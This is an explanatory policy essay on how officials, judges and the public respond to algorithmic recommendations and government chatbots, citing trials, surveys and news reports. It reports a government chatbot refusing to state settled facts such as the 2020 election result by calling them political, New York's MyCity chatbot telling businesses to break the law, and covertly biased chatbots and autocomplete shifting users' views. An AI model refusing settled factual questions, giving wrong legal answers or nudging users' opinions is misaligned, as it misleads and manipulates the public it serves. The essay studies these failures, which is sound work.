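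A third of them mentioned the scandal when asked for an example of a public body using an algorithm. The 498 who had not known that public bodies used algorithms followed the algorithm's score 6.9 per cent of the time and the consultants' 8.8 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers infer from this that the scandal caused the distrust. That is plausible, but a real difference would also be harder to detect in this smaller group. The civil servants may also have wanted to appear unprejudiced, because the panel that surveyed them had links to the government.

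The researchers also see the scandal as an example of selective adherence. It shows that a human check can fail to correct a discriminatory algorithm. But because the algorithm had already singled out families of foreign descent, we can't tell from the scandal whether employees trusted the flags more for those families or trusted them for everyone.

### Caseworkers

For *From satisficing to artificing*, Snow interviewed 13 British and American practitioners in children's services about tools that flag children at risk. Nine combined the tool with their own judgment, five ignored it and one deferred to it; two people fell into more than one category. Five of the 13 were not yet using their tool and described what they expected to do.

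The one case of deference shows why interviews may underestimate the problem. The practitioner said that even five risk flags wouldn't guide her decision. Snow then described a child with five flags whom the practitioner had met and had no worries about, and the practitioner said she would investigate at once. She may have been acting more out of caution about a child's safety than trust in the tool. Still, people can't easily report a bias they don't notice, and Snow found this one only by giving her a case to decide.

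Practitioners who combined the tool with their own judgment could usually name many of its data sources and what it predicted, while those who ignored it often could not. One who ignored it had "no clue" how it produced its score. A value flag would supply some of this knowledge. But thirteen interviews can't show that understanding a tool makes people use it well. Practitioners with the same training also understood the same tool very differently.

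Language models bring a greater risk of missing things. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) tested them on records from a large Canadian child welfare agency. The models could help trace themes through a case, but they couldn't correctly identify which notes related to the family's goals, especially in complex cases. The study measured the models' accuracy, not how much caseworkers relied on them. A caseworker who reads only a summary can't see which notes the model missed, even if the summary carries a value flag. She would need links to the original notes and time to read some of them.

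Direct evidence on officials who use these newer tools is scarce. *Value alignment in the public sector* (2026), a survey experiment registered in June, examines how management style and the framing of AI affect the decisions of officials who deal with the public, but its registry entry gives no results.

### Judges with risk scores

American courts provide evidence from real decisions. Many use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which uses a defendant's age and criminal history to score the risk that they will miss a court date or be arrested again if released before trial. Each jurisdiction then turns the scores into a recommendation using its own formula, which reflects local values.

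*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed a randomised trial of about 1,900 cases in Dane County, Wisconsin. The judge saw the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in half of them. The judge's decisions matched the PSA's recommendation in 75.5 per cent of cases when the judge saw it, compared with about 70 per cent when the judge did not. The judge's error rate did not change. An error meant demanding cash bail from someone who would not have offended or missed court, or releasing someone who would have. Following the PSA alone would have been worse than leaving the decision to the judge, largely because it would have imposed more unnecessary bail.

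*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 9,855 cases in Utah, where judges were harsher than the PSA recommended. When the PSA recommended release without bail, judges who couldn't see the recommendation released about 20 per cent of defendants, and judges who could see it released about 28 per cent. The score therefore influenced decisions in both states, though judges still often went against it.

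The same happened when states introduced scores as policy. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) calculated that full compliance with Kentucky's recommendations would have raised the release rate by 37 percentage points, but it rose by 4. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that Virginia judges changed their sentences in response to risk scores but systematically departed from the recommendations. There was no detectable gain in public safety or fall in imprisonment. Following the recommendations strictly would have reduced imprisonment overall but lengthened young people's sentences, so some of these departures may reflect a value judgment that the tool didn't include, such as mercy for the young. In an earlier draft, Stevenson and Doleac also reported that judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

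Kentucky also provides evidence of selective adherence in real decisions, outside a survey. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc cite Stevenson's finding that judges there were more likely to accept a low risk score for a white defendant and to override a similar score for a black one. The study was observational, so the cases may have differed in ways the scores did not capture.

### Telling people that a system discriminates

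The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment that came close to testing a value flag. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one from each pair. The applicants were real people who had already done timed arithmetic or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals' earnings depended on how well a chosen applicant had done.

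About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third had advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality. The rest had advice from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. The researchers told this last group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate, and showed them how much weight the model gave each characteristic.

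The professionals followed the generic model as readily as the fair one. Neither model influenced them strongly. Even when a model graded one applicant well above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. But the models still changed whom they favoured. Professionals who decided without a model favoured women, those who used the fair model showed no preference, and those who used the generic model favoured men.

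Disclosure may still have an effect. Everyone who used the generic model received the warning, so nobody knows how closely they would have followed the model without it. They also had a financial reason to follow it, because it was more accurate than the fair model in the researchers' tests (about 92 per cent against 85). In interviews, participants said they put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the advice. Officials are in the same position when a flag warns them of a problem but includes no guidance on what they may do about it.

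The paper concludes that people followed the generic model more often when it matched their own preferences. Its statistical analysis gives only limited support for this, because the professionals' stated preferences affected their choices about equally with either model or with none. The models neither removed personal bias nor clearly amplified it.

### Whether human oversight is a safeguard

EU Policy Lab (2025), summarising this experiment for the Commission, concluded that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, reviewed 41 policies that rely on human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and argued that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them. In his view, the policies then do harm by legitimising flawed tools. An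 agency can answer criticism of a tool by saying that an official makes the final decision, and can blame that official when something goes wrong.

Green proposes that agencies should have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public or its representatives would review that case before the agency could go ahead. The EU's AI Act is milder. It requires human oversight of high-risk systems and calls for overseers to be aware of automation bias.

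Others defend oversight for reasons other than catching errors. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price point out that a person may be included to take responsibility, protect someone's dignity or slow a decision down, and argue that lawmakers should specify which they want. *Better together* also links oversight to accountability and empathy, in addition to correcting bias. A claimant may reasonably want a person to hear her explanation even if that person is no more accurate than the model.

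These replies explain why an agency might keep an official in the process, but they don't answer Green's complaint about using the official's presence to justify a poor tool. The Wisconsin trial supports part of each position. The judge did better than the tool alone, so removing him would have been a mistake, but the tool did not improve his decisions. Green wants agencies to produce this kind of evidence before they adopt a tool.

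A value flag could create the same false reassurance. An official who has read that the department accepts more delay for honest claimants still can't change the threshold. If the department later says that she "knew the trade-off", it holds her responsible for a choice she didn't make.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

An agency can ask officials to record a provisional decision before the system shows its recommendation. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this and similar measures online with 199 people, who chose healthier ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI. Participants relied less on wrong advice when the measures made them think first than when they were given explanations, though they liked the most effective measures least.

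This measure may also lead people to ignore good advice. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded their own findings first were less likely to agree with the tool, whether or not it was right. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Neither experiment involved public officials, but the second suggests that the measure is suitable where officials follow a tool too closely and could make decisions worse where they already override it, as Utah's judges do.

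Deciding first could also entrench a stereotype. An official who has already written "suspicious" will find it easy to accept a high score and explain away a low one. Some of Snow's practitioners trusted their tool because it agreed with them. One said she could predict a very high score from the family's history: "usually I'm right". A value flag that appears only after the provisional decision gives such an official another reason to dismiss a score she dislikes, because she can say the threshold was only a policy choice.

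The agency does gain a useful record, because it can compare each provisional decision with the final one. If officials drop their suspicions after a low score for 60 per cent of one group but only 40 per cent of another with similar files, that is a sign of selective adherence that the agency could not see from final decisions alone. DWP hides the score altogether, which avoids both over-reliance and selective adherence at the review stage but also gives up any benefit the score might have had there.

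### A probability instead of a verdict

The best evidence on whether officials decide differently when they see a probability instead of the recommendation "investigate" again comes from Kentucky, where judges already saw whether a defendant was at low, moderate or high risk. In June 2011 a new law added a recommendation not to require money bail from low- and moderate-risk defendants. According to *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025), about 90 per cent of cases fell into those two categories just before the law, but judges released only 32 per cent of those defendants without money bail.

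Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, isolated the effect of the recommendation by comparing defendants just below the line between moderate and high risk with those just above it, before and after the law. She could do this because the method of calculating risk stayed the same. The law also required judges to consider the risk levels, which she estimated they had been doing in about 80 per cent of cases. After allowing for this, she found that the recommendation alone raised the number of lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30 to 40 per cent.

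This is compatible with the small rise in releases that Stevenson and Doleac reported, because they counted releases, while Albright counted decisions not to demand money. Stevenson also found that the effect on releases faded within a few years.

Albright's explanation is that judges who follow a recommendation can share the blame for a mistake with whoever wrote it. If a released defendant commits a crime, the public can see the mistake, but nobody can see that a detained defendant would have behaved well. Lenient decisions rose by about 15 percentage points even for people with minor charges and no risk factors. This supports Albright's explanation because judges learned nothing new about those people from the risk level.

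An agency that replaces a verdict with a probability should therefore expect officials to follow its policy less. That may be right for judges, who are legally expected to weigh each case. In a benefits office, a probability would let officials apply their own thresholds. Kentucky's judges saw three categories rather than percentages, so an exact probability might affect officials differently.

Albright's findings also suggest that a value flag naming the minister who approved the threshold could make an official *more* likely to follow the recommendation, because she knows who will share the blame. An official who already distrusts a claimant could also cite the minister's policy when it supports her suspicion and emphasise her own discretion when it doesn't. Nobody appears to have tested either effect.

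### The result under another weighting

Imai and colleagues show how much the choice of weighting can matter. They reanalyzed the Utah trial to see whether judges had decided better with the PSA under many different weightings. They gave the harm of a crime after release a weight of 1, and varied the weights on the harm of cash bail and on the regret a judge should feel over unnecessary bail. The more weight they gave the harm of cash bail, the more often they could conclude that decisions made with the PSA were better, because the PSA had made judges more lenient. Under some other weightings, judges did better without it or the result was unclear.

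They also point out that a risk score predicts only what will happen without intervention. Two defendants may be equally likely to offend if released, but bail might prevent only one of them from offending. An alternative weighting based only on the risk score would treat them alike.

The judges in the trial never saw these alternatives. The analysis shows that the weighting can change a researcher's conclusion about the tool, but no experiment described here directly tested whether seeing another weighting changes an official's decision.

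A value flag could also most easily encourage selective adherence here, because it gives the official two defensible answers. Suppose a department investigates claims with more than a 20 per cent chance of containing an overpayment, and an office handles 200 claims that each have a 30 per cent chance. Half come from members of an ethnic minority and half from the majority. Without a flag, officials investigate all 200. The department then adds a notice that these claims would have been paid without investigation under a 50 per cent threshold. Officials use the notice as a reason to pay 30 of the majority's claims without investigation, but only 10 of the minority's.

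| | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Claims with a 30 per cent chance | 100 | 100 |
| Waived by officials | 30 | 10 |
| Investigated | 70 | 90 |
| Wrongly investigated | 49 | 63 |

The numbers are invented, but they show how an accurate notice could lead to discrimination even though the model treats both groups alike. A fairness test of the model alone would not detect this discrimination.

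The risk depends on what the official may lawfully do with the information. A judge with real discretion has good reason to see how a recommendation depends on its weighting. A benefits official who must apply the department's threshold doesn't need to see on each file what a different threshold would produce. Her flag can identify the policy and who set it, and list the grounds on which she may depart from it, such as new evidence about the claimant. The department can show the people who can change the threshold how a different one would affect the totals for a month's claims, and publish the same information for claimants' organisations. It should also require a written reason for each override and compare overrides between groups, since Gaudeul and colleagues found that people override advice partly to suit their own preferences.

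## Answering the public on politically disputed questions

Someone who asks a government chatbot a question usually has only the answer and a few links, while an official who doubts a recommendation can open the file or ask a colleague. The chatbot's answer also carries the government's name. Most people ask about things like tax, driving and benefits. Some also ask who won an election or whether a policy is fair, and the operator has to decide how the chatbot should respond.

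### America.gov

President Trump launched America.gov, a chatbot for the whole federal government, on 29 September 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics* that the White House's National Design Studio built the site and that GSA, the central purchasing agency, runs it. The chatbot uses two language models, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, and draws on about 29,000 government websites. For now it only answers questions and links to official pages. From 2027 people should also be able to apply through it for services such as Medicare, the health insurance programme for older Americans.

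ABC News' *Trump touts America.gov, but government-sourced AI answers undercut many statements* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes what the America.gov chatbot said when reporters asked about subjects where the president disputes the record. On the 2020 election, it said that official sources "do not show that widespread fraud changed the 2020 presidential election outcome". It attributed recent global warming largely to human emissions. Trump has often suggested that he might seek a third term, and the chatbot cited the constitutional amendment that bars anyone from being elected president more than twice. At the launch, he said he was the first president to forgo a salary, but the chatbot listed earlier ones, including Herbert Hoover and John F. Kennedy.

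The chatbot's answers began to change while Trump was still speaking. When the reporters asked about the 2020 election again, it replied that it couldn't answer "political questions". It gave the same reply when they asked whether Trump had been impeached or convicted of a felony. Both are matters of public record. The House of Representatives impeached him in 2019 and 2021, the Senate acquitted him both times, and a New York jury convicted him of 34 felonies in 2024.

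The next morning, some users got answers and others got refusals. In *Trump's AI bot gives mixed answers on 2020 election, Jan. 6*, Lotz (2026) describes asking the chatbot at about 9:15 a.m. who won the 2020 election. It replied that it covered only government services and official information, adding, "I do not provide political commentary, including election results." A colleague in Arkansas asked the same question and got the answer that Joe Biden had won by 306 electoral votes to 232. The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) reports that the news agency AFP also got a refusal that day when it asked about election fraud. But the chatbot told AFP that official data did not support Trump's claim of the "worst inflation ever" under Biden. By about 4:45 p.m., Lotz was getting answers about the election again.

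David Nesting, a former deputy chief information officer at the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal human resources agency, gave Axios three possible innocent explanations for this. The table lists them alongside the suspicion that somebody changed the chatbot's instructions.

| Possible cause | What it would explain | What it would leave unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Staff changed the instructions or filters | Why refusals on several subjects began within hours of the launch | Why users got different replies the next morning |
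| The question was on the borderline of "too political", so chance decided each reply | Why the same question got both kinds of reply | Why refusals on several subjects began at about the same time |
| Gemini and Grok handle such questions differently | Why two users could get different replies at the same time | Why the pattern changed over the two days |
| The site reused stored answers, which it may keep for up to two hours | How one chance refusal could reach many people | Differences that lasted overnight |

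The question's wording may have mattered too. In Florida, an Axios journalist got different replies when asking who won than when asking what federal sources say about who won.

A change of instructions is the most likely trigger, given the timing on the first day, and chance or stored answers could then explain the mixed responses on the second. But that inference depends on a handful of journalists' questions, and nobody has established the cause. Fortune blamed the White House for the refusals in its headline for the Associated Press story, *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* (Weissert, 2026), but the article contains no evidence of who or what caused them. Rumman Chowdhury, who directs the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, told Axios that the cause could be probability, or the site's guardrails could be shaping its output to suit the president or his party.

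The White House said only that it would keep updating the site to provide accurate information, and GSA did not immediately answer Axios' questions about the guardrails. No official explanation appears to have followed. In October OPM launched a test version of its own chatbot for federal workforce data. FedScoop's *OPM launches beta AI chatbot for federal workforce data* (2026) reported plans to integrate it with America.gov. Questions about the workforce's size can be as political as questions about elections, so the site will need a clearer rule.

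GSA could probably settle the matter by checking its records for when the system prompt changed and which model wrote each reply. If it published dated versions of the prompt, outsiders could check as well. The federal guidance on neutral AI, M-26-04, mainly concerns the documents that agencies get from vendors, so it does not fill this gap.

### What a refusal implies

The chatbot's phrase "political commentary, including election results" classifies a documented fact as an opinion. The National Archives, a federal agency, publishes the electoral votes for every presidential election, so the result is official information, which the chatbot had just said was within its scope. A user who doesn't know who won may conclude from such a reply that any answer would take a side. That impression helps the people who dispute the result, although the refusal looks neutral.

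There are still good reasons to keep a service chatbot's scope narrow. Nobody expects a passport clerk to discuss past elections, and each new subject gives a chatbot more chances to be wrong. *(S)elected Moderation*, by AI Forensics, describes how Microsoft and Google made their chatbots refuse questions about elections after AI Forensics found factual errors in 30 per cent of Microsoft Copilot's answers to simple election questions, and after the European Commission asked for information. Refusing was a reasonable response to that error rate, since a wrong polling date can cause somebody to miss a vote. That reason for refusing is much weaker when the question is about a result that has been final for years and appears on an official page.

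An operator can keep a chatbot's scope narrow without mislabelling facts as political. Asked about a past election, the chatbot could reply, "I help with federal services and don't cover past elections. The National Archives publishes the results." The user learns that the limit comes from the chatbot's job and where to find the answer. A similar reply might suit questions about Trump's felony conviction. A state court convicted him, so a chatbot restricted to federal sources may have no suitable page to cite. If so, it could say that without calling the question political.

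A tester could easily check whether scope is the real reason for a refusal by asking who won in 2020 and who won in 2024, or whether the House impeached Bill Clinton and whether it impeached Trump. If the chatbot answers only one question of each pair, a limit on scope can't explain the refusal. The chatbot's correction of a claim about inflation under Biden raises a similar doubt. A ban on discussing elections would have allowed that correction, but a ban on political subjects should have prevented it.

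Answering also takes some judgment. "Yes, the House impeached him twice" is true of Trump but leaves out his two acquittals, which a fair answer would include. The name of the department in the Pentagon also has more than one accurate answer. On launch day the chatbot called it the Department of Defense, which was its legal name when Trump signed a 2025 executive order adding "Department of War" as a second title. An answer that gave both names and explained the difference would be more useful than a refusal, and harder to call biased.

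### A chatbot that answers only from guidance

Britain's GOV.UK Chat answers only from published guidance, so whether it can answer a question depends mainly on whether a page covers it, and the Government Digital Service seldom has to decide what counts as political. The main risk is that the chatbot will misstate the guidance.

The Government Digital Service ran two public pilots before the launch and reported the results in *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). In the first, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions on a website. In the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions in the GOV.UK app over four weeks. Accuracy rose from 76 per cent at the earliest benchmark to 90 per cent, partly because the underlying language models had improved. Subject experts and automated tools judged the answers, and an answer counted as accurate only if it met every standard for published content.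 Many of the answers that failed dealt with only part of the question.

The chatbot also left some questions unanswered. GDS noticed that people phrased some questions in ways the chatbot couldn't answer with confidence, so it enabled the chatbot to ask users what they meant. The chatbot now answers 88 per cent of the questions within its scope. If the 90 per cent accuracy figure applies to those answers, about 79 of every 100 in-scope questions get an accurate answer, 9 get a wrong or incomplete one and 12 get none.

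GDS also reported that 73 per cent of surveyed app users found the chatbot useful and 64 per cent were satisfied with it. These percentages are only a rough guide because GDS analysed just 45 survey responses.

A GDS manager told a reader that new users of the app see a message about the chatbot's purpose and scope and another about how GDS uses data from their conversations, as well as the reminder to double-check answers. These messages are sensible for routine tasks such as renewing a driving licence, but as he describes them, none is about whose policy the guidance reflects.

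The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), a British charity initiative, tested the chatbot with common tax questions in May. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) describes three of the answers:

- **A good one.** The group asked whether someone with £5,000 of bank interest needed to file a tax return. The chatbot correctly explained that savings income triggers a return only above £10,000, and that other circumstances might still require one.
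- **A wrong one.** It answered that no capital gains tax would arise if someone gave a house to their sister. Tax law generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value, so the giver may owe tax.
- **A misleading one.** A user with a pension of £33,000 asked about returning a heating payment, and the chatbot replied, "No, you do not need to give back your winter fuel payment." The £35,000 limit applies to total taxable income, so other income could take the user over it. The answer later suggested checking this, but a hurried reader might stop at "No".

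LITRG found lower accuracy than the Government Digital Service (GDS) had, though on a much smaller sample that covered only tax. GDS's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) lists among the chatbot's safeguards that it does not attempt to provide advice. A pensioner who reads "No, you do not need to give back your winter fuel payment" will probably still take it as advice.

### Simplifying unsettled law

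The pension answer turned a conditional rule into a flat "no". *Automated Legal Guidance* (2020), by the law professors Joshua Blank and Leigh Osofsky, found similar simplification in older American tools that used programmed answers, which often presented unsettled law as simple. One was the Interactive Tax Assistant, which takes a taxpayer through a series of questions on the website of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Blank and Osofsky call this "simplexity", which means that an agency explains the law clearly and simply without pointing out the underlying complexity or changing the law to reduce it. The agency may present contested law as settled, leave out exceptions or add its own interpretation. The result can favour the taxpayer or count against her.

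Official leaflets have the same fault, but Blank and Osofsky argue that automated answers are more persuasive. They arrive immediately, seem to be about the user's own case and usually have no qualifications.

The tax treatment of a business degree illustrates the problem. Under US Treasury regulations, a self-employed consultant can deduct the cost of an MBA if it improves skills she already uses in her work, but not if it qualifies her for a new trade or business. The US Tax Court has decided such cases both ways. In *Allemeier v. Commissioner* (2005), it let a salesman deduct his MBA because the degree improved skills he already used in his job. In *Link v. Commissioner* (1988), it refused a deduction to a graduate who had worked for only a summer before business school and so had no established trade.

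An automated tool might show the consultant the question, "Does the degree qualify you for a new trade or business?" A court would have to decide that point, but the tool presents it as a simple fact about her, like her age. If she clicks "yes", its answer is that she can't deduct the cost, and she may never learn that she had an argument for deducting it. A consultant who could afford a tax adviser would probably hear about that argument. Blank and Osofsky worry about this inequality because people without advisers depend most on free official guidance.

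A sentence saying that courts have disagreed about business degrees, with a link to the regulation, would be enough to warn the consultant that her "yes" might be wrong. An agency could reply that a full account of the law would be unreadable and that most people's cases are simple, and Blank and Osofsky accept that plain language has benefits. But the consultant doesn't need a history of the case law, so the answer could stay readable.

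The Administrative Conference of the United States, an independent federal agency that advises other agencies on procedure, commissioned a study from Blank and Osofsky and adopted nonbinding recommendations in June 2022 on automated tools that answer the public's legal questions. It advised agencies to be open about the limits of an answer when the law is unclear or unsettled, or when its application depends heavily on the facts. It also advised them to link to the underlying law where practicable, show when they last updated a tool, and keep a public archive that explains the changes.

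An agency can easily archive a tool's answers if they are fixed. A language model may word its reply differently each time, so the agency would have to archive the model's instructions, the source pages and a sample of replies instead. America.gov's changing answers show why this would be worth the effort. Without an archive, members of the public have to keep their own records, and LITRG advises them to take screenshots of GOV.UK Chat's answers.

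### What New York's disclaimer did not prevent

New York City added a chatbot for business owners to its MyCity website in October 2023. A notice warned that it "may occasionally produce incorrect, harmful or biased content". *NYC's AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law* (2024), by Colin Lecher of the technology news site The Markup, reports that in tests the chatbot said landlords could refuse tenants with housing vouchers, employers could take a share of their workers' tips and shops could refuse cash. All three are illegal in New York, apart from narrow exceptions. When The Markup asked the chatbot whether it could be used for professional business advice, it said yes.

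The city kept the chatbot online and strengthened the warning, telling users not to treat its responses as legal advice. In January 2026 Zohran Mamdani, the new mayor, announced that he would shut it down.

The original notice was accurate, since the chatbot did produce incorrect and harmful content. But the notice appeared with both right and wrong answers, so it gave a landlord no reason to doubt the answer about vouchers in particular. A landlord who followed the warning strictly would have had to look up the law every time, leaving little reason to use the chatbot.

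The notice also could not protect the people put at risk by the wrong answers. A tenant turned away because of her voucher, or a waiter who lost part of his tips, would never have seen it, because it was addressed to the landlord or employer who asked the question. The courts must decide whether a government is responsible for wrong official advice.

A value flag would not have been the right remedy either. City law already settled all three questions, so the chatbot had made errors rather than value judgments that needed disclosing. The city could have tested the chatbot before launch on the laws that businesses most often break, and used answers written by its own lawyers wherever the chatbot failed. Fixed answers are less flexible, but someone can check them in advance and take responsibility for them.

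### When the guidance itself is contested

A chatbot that follows its sources perfectly will repeat whatever is wrong or contested in them. Gounder (2026), in *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, points out that America.gov promises answers "only from official government sources", and that its health answers cite agencies run by Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and a longstanding critic of vaccines. Brown (2026), in *Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump's CDC on Vaccine Guidance*, reports that many pediatricians say they can no longer send families to one of those agencies, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), for reliable information on vaccines, and that some are writing their own.

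In November 2025, the CDC changed its web page on autism to state that "vaccines do not cause autism" is not an evidence-based claim. Large studies in several countries have found no link between vaccines and autism. The dispute is about facts, and the official page has the weaker evidence. A chatbot that repeated the page would mislead parents, and adding a notice that the answer depends on values would confuse them further.

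The chatbot's operator has no easy solution. If GSA's staff could overrule the CDC's pages, they would have the same power over every other agency's pages, and a future administration could use it to suppress sound guidance. The truth-seeking principle in the president's order on neutral AI doesn't clearly help, because it applies to the models that agencies buy, not the web pages they write. Attribution helps a little. If an answer begins "According to a CDC page revised in November 2025," a parent can see whose claim it is and that it recently changed, though many readers will still assume the government endorses it. If the operator knows that a page conflicts with strong evidence, it would do better to have the chatbot decline the question and suggest asking a doctor.

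Official sources can also contradict each other. In December 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency removed fossil fuels from its main page on the causes of climate change, but America.gov's launch-day answer still cited other federal pages that attribute climate change to fossil fuels. The answer therefore depends partly on which pages the software retrieves. Where federal pages conflict, the chatbot should report the conflict and say which conclusion the scientific evidence supports.

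Accurate guidance can also rest on a contested value judgment. In 2024 the British government limited the winter fuel payment to pensioners on certain means-tested benefits, and in 2025, after much protest, it restored the payment for those with incomes up to £35,000. Each version reflected a choice between saving money and protecting pensioners who were not quite poor enough for benefits. But a pensioner who asks whether she has to pay the money back only wants to know the current rule. She doesn't need to be told about the politics behind it, although the date of the rule would help, since she may remember the old one.

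If a user asks GOV.UK Chat whether the limit is fair, the guidance can supply only the government's reasons. A summary of them would look like a complete answer but give only one side. The chatbot should either attribute those reasons to the government and add the main objections, or explain that it covers only the rules and suggest a more suitable source. The House of Commons Library, for example, publishes impartial briefings on policies that Parliament is debating. Because GOV.UK Chat draws only on GOV.UK guidance, the Government Digital Service would have to add that suggestion itself.

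### Matching the answer to the question

These cases need different responses. Settled law, such as New York's rule on housing vouchers, belongs in the first row of the table with other settled facts.

| Type of question | Example | What the chatbot should do | Main mistake to avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled fact | Who won the 2020 presidential election? | Answer plainly and link to the record, or decline because of scope and still give the link | Calling the fact political |
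| Unsettled law | Can I deduct the cost of my business degree? | Give the agency's interpretation, identify the disputed point and link to the law | A flat yes or no |
| Government policy | Do I have to pay back my winter fuel payment? | State the current rule with its date and conditions | Leaving out a condition, or defending the policy |
| Open value dispute | Is it fair to limit the payment by income? | Give the government's reasons as its own along with the main objections, or decline and suggest an impartial source | Presenting the government's case as the whole answer |

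Some questions belong in more than one row. Someone who asks "Why did the government cut the winter fuel payment?" wants to know what reasons ministers gave, and perhaps also whether they were right. The chatbot can report those reasons and when ministers gave them, without endorsing them. Anyone who wants to argue about the policy can then ask a second question.

The operator shouldn't leave the language model to sort the questions. If Nesting is right that a borderline question can go either way by chance, two people who ask it on the same morning may get different treatment from the same government. Staff can list the disputed subjects they expect, decide how the chatbot should handle each, and test every question many times in different wordings to check that it does. They will have to revise the list as events unfold, and should record who approved each change and when. If staff can't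 agree where a question belongs, declining it as out of scope and linking to an official source will probably do the least harm, as long as the chatbot treats the matching question from the other party the same way.

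## How to word a disclosure and test whether it works

An agency that decides to disclose a value judgment still has to decide how to word the notice. Experiments suggest that many warnings have little effect, and that a warning strong enough to change people's minds can also make them less willing to follow good advice.

### Warnings about a biased writing assistant

The most discouraging result comes from research on autocomplete, software that suggests the next words as someone types. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026), by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, reports two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about disputed public issues. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in education. One group wrote with a language model that the researchers had instructed to favour the tests. It suggested phrases of about 24 words,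 which the writer could accept with the tab key. A second group wrote unaided, and a third read a list of the model's arguments before writing.

Dolan (2026) reports in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that people who wrote with an AI autocomplete assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale than people who wrote unaided. A list of arguments had a weaker effect. Views shifted even among the roughly 30 per cent who accepted none of the assistant's suggestions.

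The second experiment tested warnings. The researchers measured the views of 1,097 people and some weeks later asked them to write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. They warned some people about the assistant's bias before the task and others right after it. Neither warning reduced the shift. "Nothing helped," said Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. Most people who saw the biased suggestions thought the assistant was reasonable and balanced.

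This result may not carry over to an official who reads a recommendation. The participants were writing their own arguments, and Williams-Ceci suggests they may have adjusted their views to fit what they had just written. A benefits officer who reads the recommendation "investigate" instead has a file to check and a rule to apply. The experiments also measured opinions soon after the task, not decisions. As Naaman describes it, the warning told people to be careful because the AI was biased, which gave them little information they could use to correct for the bias.

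The result applies much more directly to officials who draft with AI. A policy adviser who accepts suggested sentences about tightening a benefit is doing almost exactly what the participants did, and a notice at the top of her screen probably won't protect her. The researchers wonder whether a warning has to appear beside each biased suggestion to work. A value flag appears beside the output, but that placement alone doesn't prove it would work.

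### Labels, partisan chatbots and partisan warnings

Telling people that AI wrote a message also seems to have little effect on how much it persuades them. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They attributed it to an expert AI model, to a human expert or to nobody. On average, the messages raised support by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label changed this by 0.11 points compared with no label (95 per cent confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96), so even at the low end of that range it removed less than a fifth of the effect. Nearly everyone believed the label. But the researchers chose policies on which few people have firm views, and knowing who wrote an argument isn't much of a reason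 to reject it.

Noticing a bias may not protect people from it either. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had 299 Democrats and Republicans discuss obscure political topics with a chatbot and, in a separate task, divide a city's budget with its help. The researchers had secretly made some of the chatbots liberal and others conservative. Democrats who used a conservative chatbot cut education's share by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who used a liberal one cut public safety by 6.6.

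About 54 per cent of the people who used a biased chatbot recognised the bias, but their choices did not differ significantly from other people's. People who said they knew more about AI than most were less affected in one comparison, which looked at Democrats' opinions on conservative topics, but there were only weak signs of this in the other comparisons. This is weak evidence that training would protect people, because those who know more about AI may also differ in other ways. The experiment also can't show that warnings fail, because nobody received one.

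*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) provides the best evidence that a warning can work. The researchers recruited 2,144 Americans who held a view that most academic economists reject, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT argued for the economists' view over three rounds of conversation. Before the conversation, some participants read nothing about bias, others read that AI models have biases that developers try to correct, and the rest read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. Half of this last group also saw a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from that party.

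Belief in the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 without a notice, by 0.93 after the plain partisan warning and by 0.86 after the one with the photograph. The warnings therefore reduced the effect by 23 and 28 per cent, and both weakened persuasion significantly more than the vague notice did.

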